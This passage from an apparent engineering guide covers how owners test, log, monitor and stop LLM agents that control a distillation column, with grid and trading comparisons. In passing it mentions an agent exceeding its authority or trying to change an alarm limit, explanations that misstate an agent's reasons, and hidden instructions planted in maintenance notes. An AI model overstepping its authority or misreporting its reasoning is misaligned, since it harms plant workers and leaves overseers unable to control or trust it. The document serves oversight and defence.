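| Major change | New model, new tool, wider band | Full test set and every stage of the staged release | Read |

The test set might contain 200 cases, including every unsafe control action from the hazard analysis and every mistake the agent has made in service. Each case needs many runs because an agent can act differently each time. Yagubyan cites an experiment in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs. At 50 runs per case and ten seconds a run, 100 copies of the agent could finish all 10,000 runs in under 20 minutes.

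The new version fails the test if it makes any dangerous proposal. For the other cases, engineers can compare it with the old version and investigate wherever the average setpoint has moved by more than 0.1 tonnes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that uses its old model as a benchmark in this way and has to migrate to a new model about every 12 months. If engineers adjust the prompt until it passes, they fit it to the test, so they should keep 50 of the cases back for the final run.

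The agent then regains authority one level at a time, as it meets criteria that the owner wrote down before seeing the results. For a new model, these might be a clean test set, 90 days of shadow running without a dangerous proposal, an explanation for every rejected proposal, and a process safety engineer's signature.

### A worked example: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Suppose the column's agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. An owner who had tested the old model at temperature 0 couldn't keep that setting, because newer Claude models don't accept it.

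| Evidence | After the change of model |
|---|---|
| Design and test records for the trip | Carry over |
| Worst-setpoint calculation | Carries over |
| Comparison of the simulator with the plant | Carries over |
| Gateway tests | Carry over, with a new check of the agent's output format |
| Hazard analysis | Carries over after a review of the new model's known faults |
| Replay, simulation and hardware runs | Gather again |
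| Shadow running and live column-years | Gather again |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Measure again, because the new model's mistakes may look different |

The notice period is too short to test the new model before the old one stops. If replay, simulation and hardware tests take 14 days and shadow running takes 90, the new model can start its live trial on day 104 at the earliest. The column would run under conventional control for at least 43 days after the old model stopped.

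The retired model version is dated 29 September 2025, so it lasted about 14 months. An owner who began testing it that day would have needed more than 15 months (104 days plus a column-year in the narrow band), so Anthropic would have retired the model before the agent earned its full band. Ten similar columns could collect the column-year in about five weeks, though with much less variety in the weather. For a single column, it makes more sense to base the safety case on the gateway and the trip, which the vendor can't retire.

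### What to log

After an incident, an investigator should be able to reconstruct each action without asking the agent. Ruppert lists the difficulty of tracing multi-step reasoning among the risks of agents at brokerage firms. For each proposal, the log should contain:

- the time, from a clock that the plant's other systems share
- everything the agent received, including readings, notes and search results
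- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings
- every tool call, with its reply
- the proposed setpoint, the gateway's decision and the rule it applied
- who approved the proposal and what their screen showed
- the setpoint that the steam controller then used

If the agent used an operator's login instead of its own identity, the log would show that the operator had raised the steam. Storage costs don't justify keeping only a summary of each proposal, since 35,000 proposals a year at 100 kilobytes each take up 3.5 gigabytes.

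The log can include the agent's written explanation of an action, but the explanation isn't a reliable record of the cause. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not describe the calculation that produced the setpoint. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say it is an open question whether current explainability tools are adequate for operational technology.

An experiment gives better evidence of why the agent made a decision than the agent's own explanation does. Suppose the agent raised the steam to 10.6 tonnes and wrote that the feed had increased. Engineers can rerun the logged inputs 50 times with that day's maintenance note and 50 times without it. If the setpoint averages 10.6 with the note and 10.1 without, the note probably influenced the decision, even though the agent didn't mention it. Engineers can run this test only while the vendor still offers that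 version of the model.

### Leading indicators

Dangerous excursions are too rare to show in time that an agent is getting worse, so the owner needs indicators that change earlier. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest statistical process control, which compares an indicator's new values with its usual variation. The thresholds below are examples for the column.

| Indicator | Usual level | Investigate | Return to recommending |
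|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the gateway rejects | 2 a week | 6 in a week | 8 in a week |
| Times the pressure passes 2.15 bar | 1 a week | 4 in a week | 6 in a week |
| Operator overrides | 1 a week | 4 in a week | 6 in a week |
| Average difference from a reference controller | 0.1 tonnes an hour | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The reference controller is a conventional optimiser that receives the same readings as the agent but has no connection to the valve. A growing disagreement between the two shows that something has changed, but not which of them is wrong.

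Suppose rejected proposals rise from the usual two a week to eight. If rejections occur independently at a steady average rate m, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k rejections) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If m = 2, the probability of eight or more is about 0.0011, or once in roughly 900 weeks, so chance is a poor explanation when the owner watches only one column. An owner who watches ten columns for a year sees 520 weekly counts, and has about a 43% chance of seeing at least one such week even if nothing has really changed. The probability for a single week also rises to about one in 360 if the usual rate is estimated from 20 rejections in only ten weeks of records.

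Whether rejections are independent matters more than either correction, because one faulty sensor can cause several in an afternoon. If rejections usually come in groups of four, an average of two a week is one group every two weeks, and a week with eight rejections had two groups. The probability of two or more groups in a week is about 9%, so such a week is quite ordinary. Engineers should therefore count separate episodes, and also check whether the agent made four times as many proposals as usual.

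Weekly thresholds miss slow drift. A rise from two rejections a week to three would rarely trigger an alert, but over 26 weeks it would produce about 78 rejections instead of 52, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the usual total. An unusually low count also deserves attention, because it might mean that the agent has silently failed. Three weeks without a rejection would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the agent tries even once to change an alarm limit, the owner should suspend it, regardless of the counts.

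### Rehearsing a stop

A stop drill should answer the same questions in each sector, though the answers differ.

| | Column | Grid | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order it | Any operator on shift | The dispatcher | The trader, or risk and compliance staff |
| How access ends | The gateway blocks the agent's account | The switching system blocks the account | The order system blocks the agent and cancels its open orders |
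| What takes over | Conventional control at 10 tonnes an hour | The dispatcher, with a plan to finish or reverse the current step | A trader, or a fixed program that can only reduce positions |
| Target time | Block in a second, valve moved in a minute | Block in a second, next step chosen in five minutes | Block and cancellation requests in a second |
| What remains in motion | Surplus vapour for about five minutes | Generators still changing output, customers on a single supply | Completed trades and unhedged positions |

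The local block comes first because it works without the internet or the vendor. Security staff then cancel the agent's logins and keys, including open sessions, since some systems keep a session valid for an hour after someone disables the account. They also look for requests the agent has already passed to other people or programs. The person who orders the stop shouldn't need a manager's permission or have to justify a false alarm. Where stopping is dangerous, the drill has to use the fallback engineers designed for that case.

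The most useful drill takes place on a night shift, in the middle of a task, with the internet cable unplugged. An observer times each step and compares the notes with the log. The owner could repeat the drill every six months and after each major change. After ten successful drills, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is still about 26%, so drills are better for finding faults than for proving that the stop is reliable.

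### Incident reports

Most existing reporting duties depend on the type of event and the harm, whether or not an AI agent was involved. The table lists some of the main ones, and an owner should check the current text and local rules.

| Sector | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, United States (OSHA) | A work-related death | Report within 8 hours |
| Plant, United States (OSHA) | A worker's hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Report within 24 hours |
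| Plant, United States (OSHA's process safety rule) | An actual or potential catastrophic release | Start an internal investigation within 48 hours |
| Grid, United States (Department of Energy) | Uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of demand for 15 minutes or more | Report within 1 hour |
| Grid, North America (NERC's CIP-008) | A reportable cyber security incident | Notify within 1 hour of deciding that it is one |
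| Many energy and chemical companies, EU (NIS2 Directive) | A significant cyber incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
| Trading firms, EU (DORA, the financial sector's IT resilience law) | A major IT incident | Notify within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Brokerage firms, United States (FINRA Rule 4530) | The firm concludes that it has committed a reportable breach of securities rules | Report within 30 days |

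EU trading firms must also report suspected market manipulation without delay, including spoofing by an agent. The EU AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the postponement of the Act's duties for those systems probably delays this requirement too.

If an agent exceeds its authority and the gateway blocks it, the owner will often have no duty to tell anyone outside the organisation. It should still inform the vendor, because other customers may have the same problem. A hidden instruction in a maintenance note is harder to classify, since it could be both a cyber incident and a process safety near miss, with different reporting deadlines. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise owners to add attacks on AI systems and AI failures to their incident response plans. The plan should also name who decides which kind of incident has occurred,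 including outside working hours.
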